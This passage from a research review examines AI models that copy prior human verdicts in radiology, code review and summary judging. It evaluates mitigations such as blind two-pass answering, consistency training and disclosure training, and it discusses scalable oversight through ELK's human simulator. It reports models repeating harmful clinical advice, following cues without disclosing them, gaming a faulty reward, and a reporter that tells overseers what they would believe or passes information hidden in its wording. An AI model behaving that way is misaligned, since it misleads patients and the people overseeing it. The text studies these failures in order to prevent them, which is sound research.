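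Because the models copied even when told not to, Lopez and colleagues also tried giving them reasons to doubt the clinician. In one version, the prompt described the user as inexperienced and prone to errors. In another, the clinician's text opened with an admission of low confidence. A third combined the two. They tested these versions on GPT-5 without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash.

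All three versions restored the right diagnoses that GPT-5 and Gemini had missed because of misleading input, and the "inexperienced" prompt did the same for Claude. With the admission of low confidence, Claude listed the right diagnosis in 73% of runs, slightly more than the 70.5% from the case alone. The benefit was smaller for the diagnosis at the top of the list, where Claude recovered much of its loss but GPT-5 and Gemini recovered little or nothing.

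The prompts also reduced the copying of harmful steps. These are averages for the three models:

| Possible harm | Repeated in more than half of the runs: before, after | Repeated in at least one of 20 runs: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 23.2%, 2.8% | 53.1%, 20.7% |
| Moderate | 24.2%, 1.2% | 53.5%, 19.0% |
| Severe | 7.7%, 0.5% | 31.1%, 23.5% |
| Death | 3.7%, 2.9% | 29.6%, 23.5% |

There is little evidence on whether the new prompts change how much of the most dangerous advice GPT-5 repeats. The published percentages fit a total of 27 potentially fatal steps. GPT-5 repeated 11 of these at least once with the standard prompt and between 10 and 14 with the new prompts.

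The models still benefited fully from good advice. When the clinician was an expert, the models included the right diagnosis, and ranked it first, about as often as before, even though the prompt called the expert inexperienced or unsure. Lopez and colleagues suggest that software should ask clinicians to flag their doubts, but a doctor who is confidently wrong would have none to flag. A hospital could include those cases by adding the statement about inexperience or doubt to every prompt, since the models in this experiment still benefited about as much from expert advice when it was added.

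It is less clear whether the method would work against a verdict that states a wrong answer. The misleading clinician only left the right diagnosis off the list, and the researchers did not try these prompts when the clinician argued for a wrong one. A similar warning failed when MedGemma was given a report that directly answered the question. MedGemma was also much worse at reading X-rays than these models were at diagnosing written cases, and a warning that gives a model a reason to rely on its own judgment helps only if that judgment is good.

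### Keeping only repeated recommendations

Models do not always copy harmful suggestions, so Lopez and colleagues ran each case 20 times and kept only the clinician's steps that appeared in more than half of the runs. On average across the 21 model variants, this removed 58% to 84% of the harmful steps that had appeared at least once, depending on their severity. It kept 73% of an expert's helpful steps but filtered out 21%.

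The comparison makes the filter look better than it is, because a doctor who runs the model once would not see every step that appears across 20 runs. If a harmful step has a 30% chance of appearing in any one run, it will appear in more than half of 20 runs less than 2% of the time, so the filter nearly always removes it. But a harmful step with a 70% chance will pass the filter 95% of the time, so the doctor is more likely to see it than if she had run the model once.

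The method therefore works only against occasional copying. It would have removed every potentially fatal step for 10 of the 21 variants, but GPT-4o still kept 30% of such steps and Llama-3.3-70B kept 33%. It would do nothing for a model that repeats "no collapse" from the report in every run.

### Citing evidence before scoring

Tapwal and colleagues' procedure, Proof-Before-Preference, makes a judge commit to evidence before it states a preference. The judge first writes notes on the accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency of two summaries, citing the exact passage behind each note. The notes are then locked, and the judge uses only them to score each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion. It adds up the scores to rank the summaries and must justify the ranking from the notes.

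The researchers compared this with a direct choice, and with a prompt that named the same four criteria but did not lock any notes. The table shows Gemma-2-9B's results on 1,000 pairs of summaries, first without labels and then with a label crediting the first summary to a language model and the second to older software.

| Procedure | No labels: first, second, tie | Labels shown: first, second, tie |
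|---|---|---|
| Direct choice | 540, 460, 0 | 1,000, 0, 0 |
| Criteria only | 97, 63, 840 | 680, 105, 215 |
| Locked notes | 34, 29, 937 | 39, 36, 925 |

The labels had almost no effect on the judge when its notes were locked, and the other four judges showed the same pattern. When the researchers replaced swapped labels with true ones, the judges changed 5% to 22% of their decisions with locked notes, compared with 76% to 85% when they chose directly. Naming the criteria was not enough to stop the labels from influencing the judges.

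Two people checked 100 of these pairs and called 94 and 92 of them ties, so a tie was usually the right answer. But a judge that calls nearly everything a tie will also seem unaffected by labels, and these results do not show whether it would still recognize a clearly better summary. The rates of changed decisions are also hard to interpret. When Mistral-7B chose directly, it picked the first summary in all 1,000 pairs with true labels and all 1,000 with swapped labels, yet it reportedly changed 76% of its decisions between the two sets.

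The labels also stayed in the prompt while the judge wrote its notes, so they could have influenced which passages it cited. They named a source but did not indicate which summary was better. The experiment gives some reason to think that collecting evidence first helps, but a stricter procedure would hide the verdict until the judge had finished its notes.

### Answering before seeing the verdict

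Lopez and colleagues recommend that when a model conforms easily, the clinician should get its opinion before entering her own. A hospital could build this into its software as a two-pass procedure.

In the first pass, the model receives the X-ray without the report. It answers the question, describes what it sees and gives a probability that the lung has collapsed. The software stores this answer where the model cannot alter it. In the second pass, the model receives the X-ray, its first answer and the report. It may change its answer only if it can point to something in the image that it missed or misread. For example, it could change its answer because "the line I took for the edge of the lung continues beyond the ribs, so it is a fold of skin", but not because "the radiologist saw no collapse".

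The software needs to store the first answer, because a model that has committed to an answer may still abandon it later. In Lopez and colleagues' experiment with open disagreement, GPT-4o nearly always gave up a correct diagnosis it had already chosen, although the models in that experiment had seen an expert's reasoning at the start, so their first choices were not blind. If the software kept only the final answer, a second pass would make such a model no more useful.

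Requiring a reason is a weaker safeguard, since models can write convincing arguments for answers they took from a hint. It would be safer for a new run, which has not seen the report, to check whether the fold of skin is there. In Liu and Gao's work on code, DeepSeek-chat refuted most false assurances only when asked to check each claim, which suggests that separate checks help.

The earlier example of 1,000 X-rays shows what the hospital could gain. The radiologist has misread 100 of them, and the blind model contradicts her in 260 cases and is right in 80 of those. Suppose that in the second pass it withdraws 120 of its 180 false alarms, but also 15 of its 80 valid objections. The cases then fall into three groups:

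| Model's answers | Cases | Radiologist wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicts her in both passes | 125 | 65 (52%) |
| Contradicts her when blind, then accepts her verdict | 135 | 15 (11%) |
| Agrees with her when blind | 740 | 20 (3%) |

An expert with little time could start with the 125 cases where the model kept its objection and find 65 of the 100 mistakes. Reviewing the 135 withdrawn objections as well would raise the total to 80. The withdrawal figures are invented, and a model that withdrew every objection would leave the first group empty. But the expert would still have the 260 disagreements from the blind pass, whatever happened in the second pass.

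### Linear sequential unmasking

Forensic scientists have developed a similar procedure for people. In 2008, the letter *Sequential Unmasking* warned that DNA analysts often have to interpret ambiguous results and tend to see what they expect. Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015), in *Letter to the Editor- Context Management Toolbox*, proposed a method called *linear sequential unmasking*. A fingerprint examiner first analyses the print from the crime scene without seeing the suspect's print, and states how confident they are in it. They then see the suspect's print and may revise their first analysis only within limits that depend on that stated confidence. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* adds that examiners should document any changes.

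This order is meant to prevent circular reasoning, in which features of the suspect's print guide what the examiner sees in the other print. According to Dror, the FBI put more emphasis on it partly because the bureau had wrongly matched the fingerprint of Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer, to one from the 2004 Madrid train bombings.

An examiner needs the suspect's fingerprint to make a comparison, and the print is not a verdict. But Dror applies the same principle to other people's conclusions. For example, crime scene investigators should form their own theory of what happened before they hear the police's theory. The aim is to change the order in which people get information, not to withhold it. The two-pass procedure treats the radiologist's report the same way.

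The two-pass procedure could use the rule about confidence. The software could require stronger evidence to change the model's blind answer if the model had given a 95% probability of collapse than if it had given 55%. This would work only if the model's probabilities were reliable, so the hospital would need to check them against cases with known answers.

Forensic scientists also use *evidence line-ups*, in which an examiner must pick the matching print from several that don't match. A similar test could show a model one X-ray with several reports and ask which of them fits. The model could not pass by repeating a report, because the reports would contradict one another. For casework, *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) offers a worksheet that helps examiners put the information in order and makes their decisions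 more transparent.

Information is easier to hide from a model than from a person. Dror describes judges who have to examine evidence to decide whether it is admissible, and who cannot forget it if they exclude it. The remedy is to have a different judge decide admissibility. A hospital can instead start a new run of the same model, as long as the software carries nothing over from the earlier run.

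### What hiding the verdict costs

The most obvious drawback of hiding the verdict is that the model loses expert information. In the medical experiments, models were more accurate with an expert's reasoning or a correct note than without, though some of the gain came from copying.

The harm in hiding an earlier verdict from the model depends on who uses the model's answer. A doctor who already has the report loses nothing if the model hasn't seen it, because she can weigh the two opinions herself. If software acts on the model's answer without human review, hiding an accurate report just makes its actions less accurate. In the compliance experiment, there was little to lose by hiding the earlier classifier's verdict, since the classifier was right only half the time.

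Hiding the verdict also can't give a model skills it lacks. In the test with one question per X-ray, MedGemma-27B's answers without a report matched the new image no better than chance, so its independent opinion would be of no use to a doctor.

Two passes need not double the computation. On a yes-or-no question, the software can compare the blind answer with the report and run the second pass only when they conflict. In the example, this adds 260 runs for 1,000 cases, or 26%. The 20-run filter takes far more computation. Among the prompts that Kapetanovic and colleagues tested, the warning added only 6% to the amount of text the model processed and wrote, and step-by-step analysis added 18%. The extra expert time is probably a larger burden than the extra computation, since a blind model raises more false alarms.

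### Verdicts woven into the record

A prior score in its own field is easy to delete, but the verdict in a radiology report may be spread over many sentences. Reports often have a section of detailed findings followed by an "impression", which gives the radiologist's conclusions. Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues tested the effect of deleting either section in 1,702 cases whose reports had both. MedGemma was almost as unresponsive to a new X-ray without the impression as with the full report, and the rate at which it changed its answer differed by at most 0.3 percentage points. When it had only the impression, it changed its answer 4.4 points more often than with the full report.

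Deleting every sentence about the finding being asked about worked much better, making the model about as responsive to the image as it was with no report. The hospital can keep the rest of the report, but the software needs the question in advance and has to identify every relevant sentence, including indirect ones. For example, a remark that a chest drain is "in good position" does not mention a collapsed lung, but it reveals that someone diagnosed one.

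Dror discusses the same difficulty in autopsies. A pathologist can't avoid seeing a dead person's race, which may bias the conclusion, but can assess X-rays of the injuries without knowing the person's race. Dror also recommends *compartmentalization*, in which people who work on one part of a case do not learn the findings from other parts. For example, the person who collects fingerprints at a crime scene should not also compare them in the laboratory. A hospital could similarly have one system read the whole record and prepare a file without verdicts, and a separate model judge the case from that file.

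Some information can't be divided in this way. A troponin result, for example, reflects both a doctor's suspicion and the state of the heart. If the hospital deletes the result, it hides the suspicion from the model but also removes some of the best evidence of whether the doctor was right.

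## Training models to check the evidence

When a hospital can't remove the verdict from the file, a developer can still try to change how the model responds to it. Ordinary training favours copying because the verdict usually matches the label. The methods below make that match less reliable, reward results that copying can't produce, or train the model to disclose when it relied on the verdict. Most of the evidence concerns opinions that a user states in the prompt, and only a few experiments test something like a report or label already in the file.

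### Verdicts that no longer predict the label

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, trained Google's Flan-PaLM models on claims paired with uninformative opinions. They made the claims from labelled examples in 17 public datasets, such as the claim that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment. In each prompt, an invented professor agreed or disagreed with the claim, regardless of whether it was true. The model had to say whether it agreed with the claim, and the correct answer in training depended only on whether the claim was true.

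Before training, they asked each model about the claims without the professor's opinion and removed any claims it got wrong. They reasoned that a model can't learn that truth is independent of opinion if it doesn't know what is true, and may learn to answer at random.

They then tested the models on false sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446. When no opinion was given, all the untrained models except the smallest rejected nearly all of these. When a mathematics professor endorsed the sums, all the models tended to agree. After training, the larger models rejected nearly all the sums with or without the endorsement, although the training data contained no arithmetic. The smallest model got worse and accepted every sum. On questions without a right answer, such as political ones, the models repeated the user's view only 5 to 10 percentage points less often than before training.

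To apply this to X-rays, a developer would put a randomly chosen verdict, "collapse" or "no collapse", beside each film and score the model's answer against the true state of the lung. The table gives the expected share of correct answers for a model that can read films with 70% accuracy.

| Policy | Real verdicts, 90% right | Random verdicts | Only wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the verdict | 90% | 50% | 0% |
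| Contradict the verdict | 10% | 50% | 100% |
| Read the film and ignore the verdict | 70% | 70% | 70% |

When the verdicts are random, the model does best by reading the film. Randomizing also restores the full reward for learning to read films. In the earlier calculation, a 90% accurate verdict reduced that reward by nearly two thirds.

Only the written verdict is random, so the model can still use other shortcuts, such as a chest drain visible in the film. It also learns that verdicts are worthless, which isn't true of real radiologists' verdicts. If the developer copies Wei and colleagues' filter, the training leaves out the films that the model misreads, so the model learns to trust its own readings without getting better at them.

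Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Words or Vision*, applied a similar idea to images. They paired questions about ordinary pictures with text that supported the right answer, text that supported a wrong one, or an irrelevant passage. They included supporting text because a model trained without it might learn to reject all text. Fine-tuning on such data raised LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy with wrong text from 29% to 71%, while the original model scored 79% with no text. This is one of the experiments closest to showing a model an earlier verdict, since the text implied an answer and no user was pressing for it. But the model could already read these pictures well, and models often can't read X-rays well.

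### Answering as if the verdict were absent

*Consistency training* uses the model's own blind answers as labels, so it doesn't require knowing the right answers. In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 Turbo a plain question and saved its response. They then added a cue to the question, such as a user's remark that the answer might be B, and trained the model to give the saved response anyway. If x′ is the question with the cue and y is the saved response, the training minimizes −log p(y | x′). In the notation used earlier, this pushes A(e, v) towards A(e).

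They trained on one kind of cue, a user's suggestion, and tested eight others. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, the model chose a particular wrong answer when a cue pointed to it. The control model had further training on its own responses, but without cues.

| Cue | Before | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
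| The same question appears earlier with a wrong label | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| The prompt contains an argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Average of the eight untrained cues | 43 | 38 | 27 |

The second and third rows are the most relevant to prior verdicts. Training on users' suggestions removed nearly three quarters of the effect of a wrong label, but only about an eighth of the effect of a wrong argument. Chua and colleagues suggest that the model copies faulty steps from an argument, whereas most other cues only draw it towards an answer. A radiology report that describes the lung before concluding is probably more like an argument than a label.

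The method reduced ordinary accuracy only slightly. Without cues, the model scored 61.5% after training, compared with 62.9% before training and 61.1% for the control. Its accuracy fell more, from 52.4% to 45.0%, on unusual tasks that require repeating a user's mistakes.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tested the same method on newer models, along with a version that trains the model's internal activity. That version penalizes the squared difference between the model's activity on the two prompts, measured over the text that both prompts end with. In four Gemma models, the share of wrong suggestions resisted rose by 10 to 13 percentage points after training on responses and by 11 to 15 after training on activity. Gemini 2.5 Flash already resisted 86%, which rose to 89% after training on responses and 87% after training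 on activity. Its accuracy on questions without a suggestion fell from 90.3% to 89.1% and 87.8%, respectively, while the Gemma models' accuracy mostly stayed level or improved slightly. The test questions were new, but the cue was again a user's suggestion, so these results provide little evidence about other kinds of cue.

The main flaw of consistency training is that it teaches a model to repeat its blind answers even when they are wrong. If it worked perfectly in the earlier example of 1,000 X-rays, the model's accuracy with the radiologist's verdict in view would fall from 91% to its blind level of 80%, because it would repeat all 200 of its blind errors. It would correct 80 of her 100 mistakes instead of 55, but it would also wrongly contradict her in 180 cases instead of 45. In one test, MedGemma-27B's blind answers matched new X-rays no better than chance, so consistency training would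 teach a model like it to repeat guesses.

Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the model behaves well on the clean prompt, and that a model might learn to ignore too much. A hospital could get the same blind answers by deleting the report. Training is therefore most useful when the verdict is scattered through a record and hard to delete in daily use. Even then, the developer needs clean copies of the training cases, and none exists for an X-ray that shows a chest drain.

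### Changing the evidence and keeping the verdict

A developer can also keep the text the same and change the image. If two films with the same report require opposite answers, a model that copies the report must get one of them wrong.

Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, trained a model called CORAL using pairs of very similar medical images that had different right answers to the same question. The model earned 1 point for answering correctly about the original image and another 0.5 if its answer changed when they swapped the image. The input contained no earlier verdict, so the aim was to stop the model from guessing from the question.

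After training, accuracy on 400 questions from four medical benchmarks rose from 57% to 63%. The share of questions that the model got wrong with the real image but right with a scrambled one fell from 14% to 6%. But the share on which it gave the same answer to both images worsened, rising from 52% to 70%. Zafar and colleagues drew training images from three of the four benchmarks. On the fourth, accuracy rose by 6 points, which could be due to chance.

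The reward has a loophole, because a model earns half a point for changing from one wrong answer to another. A stricter rule would give points only if both answers were right.

Some methods hide part of the image instead of swapping it. *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) favours responses that earn a high reward and become less likely when, for example, 60% of the image is masked. *Faithful-MR1* (2026) masks the relevant region, identifies the words in the model's response that depend on it, and rewards attention to the image at those words, but only if the answer is correct. A masked X-ray is a weaker test than a swapped one because a model might notice that something is missing without having read what was there. *CF-VLM* (2025) edits one critical detail of an image and trains the model to recognize that the original text no longer fits. In radiology,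 this would mean adding a lung collapse to an X-ray whose report says there is none.

An approach that takes fewer resources is to choose training examples in which the image adds the most information. In *Focusing Where Vision Matters* (2026), a model trained this way was more accurate than one with ordinary training when misleading text accompanied the image, and about as accurate without that text.

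Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARGO-VL*, varied both the image and the text to make four versions of each question, in which both sources were right, only the image was right, only the text was right, or neither was. Training rewarded the model for answering correctly, for relying on the right source, and for declining to answer when both sources were wrong. The reward was larger if the model's answers were right across all four versions. The table shows results for Qwen3.5-9B on questions held out from training. The middle column is for a model trained on the same data but rewarded for each version separately.

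| Version of the question | Before training | Separate rewards | Group rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the image is right | 41.8% | 43.1% | 48.1% |
| Only the text is right | 89.5% | 99.6% | 100.0% |
| Neither is right | 85.0% | 96.8% | 98.2% |

Group rewards helped when only the image was right, but the model still failed on more than half of those questions. It may have been hard to tell which source to believe, since a false text can look as plausible as a true one. In one example, the image supported the year 2019 and the text gave 2020. Like a wrong prior verdict, the false text supplies a wrong answer, but nobody had examined the image to produce it. More than half of the training groups came from the same benchmark as the test. On a separate benchmark, the model's preference for text over images shrank from about 8 percentage points to 3.

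A developer could close more loopholes by pairing each film with both possible verdicts. The model would see one film that shows a collapse and one that does not, each once with "collapse" beside it and once with "no collapse", and would be rewarded only if all four answers were right. A model that copies the verdict, contradicts it, or always answers "collapse" would get two of the four right and earn no reward. A model that ignores the verdict and reads each film with 70% accuracy would earn the reward in 49% of these groups of four. The two films would still have to match in other respects, or the model could look for the chest drain instead of the collapse.

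### Labels that do not come from the verdict

All of these methods except consistency training need labels that are independent of the verdict. Labels that repeat the verdict can also undo earlier training. In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B consistency training, which cut the influence of cues it had not been trained on from 10% to 2.5%. They then trained it with a deliberately faulty reward that gave credit for the wrong answer whenever a cue pointed to it. The model then followed the cues more than 99% of the time. A hospital might cause a milder version of this reversal if it took a model trained to check the evidence and fine-tuned it on labels from the hospital's own reports.

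Correct labels alone don't solve the problem. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a training set in which users ask for the greatest common divisor of two numbers and supply the right answer, which the model confirms. The model learns to confirm users' answers in general, including wrong ones, because the users in the training data were always right and agreeing with them worked as well as doing the calculation.

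Zafar and colleagues similarly found that rewarding correct answers did not make a model depend more on images. They tested an existing version of their base model that had been trained this way on about 23,000 questions about medical images. Replacing the image with a blank one lowered its accuracy by 12.5 points, compared with 13 points for the base model. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Mitigating Sycophancy in Medical Vision Language Models*, even found that medical fine-tuning made models more likely to give in to social pressure.

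*Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. Training on 440 images, mainly with a reward for correct answers, raised a small model's accuracy on "vision-grounded" questions from 21.5% to 39.3%. The training did not change the part of the model that processes images, so the model must have either made better use of that part's output or become better at the format. The test had only 100 examples. Still, correct labels seem likely to help most when the text does not reveal the answer.

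Rewarding the reasoning as well as the answer could help, but a model could still earn rewards by repeating the human verdict. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (Beigi, Shen and colleagues, 2025) rewards each reasoning step by how much it reduces the model's uncertainty about the correct answer, and reports less sycophancy in three language models. However, if verdicts in the training data were usually right, a step that repeats one, such as "the radiologist saw no collapse", would also reduce uncertainty and earn a reward.

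For X-rays, independent labels could come from a CT scan taken within the hour or from experts who have not seen the report. For code, they could come from a failed test or a vulnerability found later. But as with the sepsis labels, a case that nobody suspected is unlikely to get a correct label this way, so a hospital would also need experts to review some randomly chosen cases.

Randomizing the verdicts gives the developer more wrong verdicts to train on from these expensive labels. If radiologists are right 90% of the time, 1,000 expert-labelled films come with only about 100 wrong verdicts. If the developer shows the model each film twice, once with each verdict, the same labels provide 1,000 wrong verdicts. However, planted mistakes may be easier to spot than real ones.

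The timing of these changes also matters. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy at successive stages of training in open models. Much of it was already present after training on general text and example responses, and later training on human preferences often changed it little. The paper therefore recommends better data at every stage.

### Training a model to disclose the cue

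Turpin and colleagues' main method tries to make the copying visible rather than stop it. They looked for questions on which a cue had changed Llama's answer without Llama mentioning the cue. Another AI model edited the reasoning Llama had written when the cue was absent, so that it switched to the cued answer and gave the cue as the reason. They then trained Llama on the edited reasoning.

They then trained with the faulty reward for following cues to see whether the habit would last. The table gives averages for the five kinds of cue that the disclosure training did not cover.

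| First stage of training | Influence disclosed, before faulty reward | Influence disclosed, after faulty reward | Undisclosed cue-following, after faulty reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 11% | 88% |
| Consistency training | 4% | 1% | 99% |
| Disclosure training | 43% | 94% | 6% |

By the end, all three models followed the cues almost every time, so disclosure training reduced only undisclosed copying, which a reader would miss. Before training with the faulty reward, the consistency-trained model did better even on this measure, following cues without disclosing them 2.5% of the time compared with 6%, because it rarely followed cues.

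The model's accuracy on questions without cues fell slightly, from 73% to 70% after disclosure training and to 71% after consistency training.

A disclosure is useful only if the model doesn't make it every time. Before the faulty reward, when the model's answer did not depend on an untrained cue, it still claimed to be influenced by the cue about 3% of the time. By the end, it claimed this almost every time. The disclosures also became less informative. Early ones often named the answer that the reasoning would otherwise have supported, which is what a doctor would want to know, while later ones mostly just mentioned a hint.

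Suppose again that a model agrees with the doctor in 100 cases and that 30 of those answers depend on her verdict. If it discloses her influence in 43% of the 30 and wrongly reports it in 3% of the other 70, about 20% of the answers without a disclosure still depend on her verdict. With the untrained model's disclosure rate of 8%, the figure is 28%.

Even this modest gain may not carry over to radiology. Every cue in the experiment pointed to a wrong answer, while most doctors' verdicts are right. This difference may matter because DeepSeek-R1 disclosed harmful hints far more often than helpful ones.

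### Overcorrection

A model trained not to rely on verdicts may start rejecting them without checking the evidence, as the first table in this section shows. On yes-or-no questions, contradicting every verdict scores 100% if all the training verdicts are wrong, and it beats a 70% accurate reading of the film whenever more than 70% of them are wrong. With more than two options, the model can safely rule out the suggested one if every verdict is wrong, but it must still choose among the rest.

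Beigi and colleagues cite earlier work in which attempts to reduce sycophancy made models reject correct statements or stubbornly defend wrong answers. Several of the experiments above could not have detected this. Wei and colleagues' sums were all false, so a model that disagreed with everything would have scored perfectly. Irpan and colleagues trained models on suggestions that were always wrong and tested them with wrong suggestions or none. A model that avoided whatever the user suggested would have done well on both tests. Chua and colleagues chose the suggested answer at random during training, so it was sometimes right, but their tests also used only wrong cues.

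*Hearing is Believing?* (2026) uses 5,000 examples to train models that answer questions about audio. Three quarters of the examples teach the model to resist a misleading correction from the user, and one quarter teach it to accept a valid one. A model that never changed its first answer could get most of these examples right, so it is important that the paper measures the two abilities separately.

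A model can also overcorrect by refusing to answer. When Jiang and colleagues used fixed penalties for unsupported answers and needless refusals, their model declined to answer 42% of the questions on the separate benchmark. When they instead adjusted the penalties during training to keep both kinds of error within set limits, it declined 1.1%.

### A direct test

No published experiment seems to train a model with radiologists' reports, teachers' marks or code reviewers' approvals in its input and then measure how many new mistakes it corrects. The closest experiments are those by Deng and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues for images, and those by Chua and colleagues with wrong labels and arguments for text. Results on user opinions may apply poorly to reports, which are usually right, contain detailed observations and put no social pressure on the model.

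Researchers could test this kind of training directly by pairing each film with different reports and training a model on the pairs, using labels from independent experts. They would then test the model on radiologists' real mistakes at another hospital, and on kinds of verdict that were not in its training data, such as a test order or a bare diagnostic label. They would also need to include correct verdicts to check whether the model wrongly rejects them.

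The trained model would have to do better than the original model does without the report, because deleting the report is much easier than training. In the example of 1,000 X-rays, the original model catches about 80 of the radiologist's mistakes without the report. Training would be worth the effort if the model could catch about as many with the report, while raising far fewer than 180 false alarms.

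## What copying does to scalable oversight

A hospital can settle a disputed X-ray with a CT scan, but people who supervise advanced AI will often have no such independent check. Scalable oversight therefore relies on AI reviewers to find mistakes that people miss, and a model that copies human verdicts finds few of them.

Suppose an engineer judges whether each of 100 program changes is safe, and an AI then reviews the same changes. Each is right 90% of the time. If the AI judges the code for itself and its errors are independent of hers, both are right on 0.9 × 0.9 × 100 = 81 changes and both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 × 100 = 1. They agree on these 82 changes and are right on 98.8% of them. On the other 18, each is right on nine, so the AI contradicts nine of the engineer's ten errors.

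Now suppose the AI sees her verdicts, copies a random 80% of them and judges the remaining 20 changes independently. Its accuracy is still 90%, because her verdicts are as accurate as its own. The two agree on all 80 copied verdicts and on 82% of the other 20, for a total of 96.4. The AI contradicts 1.8 of her errors, a fifth as many as before. The verdicts they agree on are right for 72 of the copied changes and 16.2 of the others, so 88.2 out of 96.4 are right, or 91.5%.

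| Reviewer | Right answers | Agreement with the engineer | Her errors contradicted | False alarms | Agreed answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent AI | 90 | 82 | 9 | 9 | 98.8% |
| AI that copies 80% | 90 | 96.4 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 91.5% |
| AI that copies everything | 90 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 90% |
| AI that is always right | 100 | 90 | 10 | 0 | 100% |

### Why agreement with people is a poor test

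A developer who chose a reviewer by its agreement with the engineer would prefer both copying AIs to the one that is always right, because the perfect AI loses ten points for correcting her mistakes. Testing against correct answers would identify the perfect AI, but it would not separate the independent AI from the copiers, since all three score 90. The correction rate does separate them, falling from 90% with no copying to 18% when the AI copies 80% of the verdicts. Checking the AI's objections does not, because half of them are right in both cases.

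High agreement also makes both reviewers look more accurate than they are. Someone who sees 96.4% agreement and assumes that the reviewers are independent and equally accurate would solve *a*² + (1 − *a*)² = 0.964 for the accuracy *a* and conclude that each is right about 98% of the time. They would then expect fewer than one in a thousand agreed answers to be wrong, when about one in 12 actually is.

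Agreement can still be a warning sign when it is higher than the engineer's own accuracy. She is right on only 90 changes, so she and the AI can't both be right on more than 90. If they agree on 96.4, at least 6.4 of the agreed answers must be wrong. This test requires only an estimate of her accuracy, but in this example it would miss an AI that copied less than about 44% of her verdicts.

### The human simulator

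The AI in this example copied verdicts that it could see. A model can also learn to predict what people would conclude, and then its input contains no verdict to delete. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains the problem with an imaginary vault that holds a diamond. An AI system called the predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a given series of actions. Some actions would let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the footage still looks normal. To forecast that footage correctly, the predictor must have some internal representation of the tampering. The developers therefore add a *reporter*, which uses the predictor's internal activity to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the vault.

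The developers hope to get a *direct translator*, a reporter that puts the predictor's findings into human terms. Training may instead produce a *human simulator*, which reports what a person would conclude from the footage. Both reporters match the labels when the people who labelled the footage are right, but only the simulator matches them when those people are wrong, so it scores higher. If the developers removed every misjudged scene, the two would score equally, and the labels still would not favour the translator. The simulator would later report that the diamond was safe whenever a theft was too clever for people to detect.

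### Remedies and their counterexamples

Christiano and his co-authors first consider better training data. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool the other observers, and then label the scenes knowing what really happened. A reporter that simulated the observers would get some of those scenes wrong. But a reporter could instead learn to detect every trick a person could think of, and still miss tricks that depend on knowledge no person has.

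AI assistants could extend people's knowledge, for example through debate. But training a predictor may be a much more efficient way to acquire knowledge than explaining things to people, so the predictor could still contain information that the assisted people lack. The reporter could then learn to predict what those people would conclude. Another plan is to search for the best possible model of the world and have people use it, but that model might not contain anything they would recognize as a diamond.

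The other remedies add a penalty during training that should fall more heavily on the simulator.

| What the penalty targets | Why it might favour the translator | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | A simulator has to contain a model of human reasoning | Translating a very large predictor may be even more complex |
| Computation | The translator can reuse the predictor's work | Simulating a person may be cheap on the training cases |
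| Use of the predictor's last results, such as the finished footage | The translator needs only the events behind the footage | A thief disables the camera first and decides later whether to steal, so what people will believe is settled before what is true |
| Ability to work with many different predictors | The simulator needs only the footage, which any predictor supplies | The simulator can check which predictor it has and give nonsense answers with any other |
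| Inconsistency between cases | The simulator reports obvious tampering but not the same tampering when it is hidden | The simulator can learn to give answers that look consistent to people |

These counterexamples show that a remedy could fail, not that it usually would. The authors reject a proposal as soon as they can describe one plausible case that defeats it, because they want a method that works however capable AI becomes. They consider the penalties on computation and inconsistency less clearly refuted than the other remedies. Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that a solution that works in every case exists.

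Their organization, the Alignment Research Center, later invited proposals from the public. It received 197 and awarded 32 prizes, according to its *ELK prize results*. Some proposals rewarded a reporter for giving different answers about two different scenes that look identical on camera, but a reporter could earn this reward by varying its answers at random. Others rewarded a reporter whose answers helped a second AI with some task, but the two AIs could pass information through the choice of words.

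In an experiment inspired by this problem, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) told the model how unreliable its evaluator was. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* describes how they had Qwen2.5-7B judge whether a user's answers to simple sums were correct. When the user was wrong, the model earned 1 point for disagreeing and between 0.5 and 1.5 points for agreeing. Each prompt described how much the evaluator rewarded agreement. In the final test, the prompt described an evaluator that gave no reward for agreeing with a wrong answer, a description the model had never seen in training.

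The model accepted 21.6% of the wrong answers, compared with 47.9% after the same training without descriptions. Three of the nine training runs failed to produce the improvement. The method also relied on a reward that depended on whether the sum was actually right, and in about half of the cases with a wrong answer, the reward was higher for disagreeing. People who cannot detect a theft could not supply such a reward or describe their own blind spots accurately.

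### Weak-to-strong training

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied the labelling problem by using a weak model in place of people. They trained a small model, the supervisor, on correct labels, had it label new examples and trained a much stronger model, the student, on those labels. They measured the *performance gap recovered*, which is the student's gain over its supervisor divided by the gain it would have made with correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and a student trained on correct labels 90%, the figure is 0.5, whereas a student that copies its supervisor perfectly gets 0.

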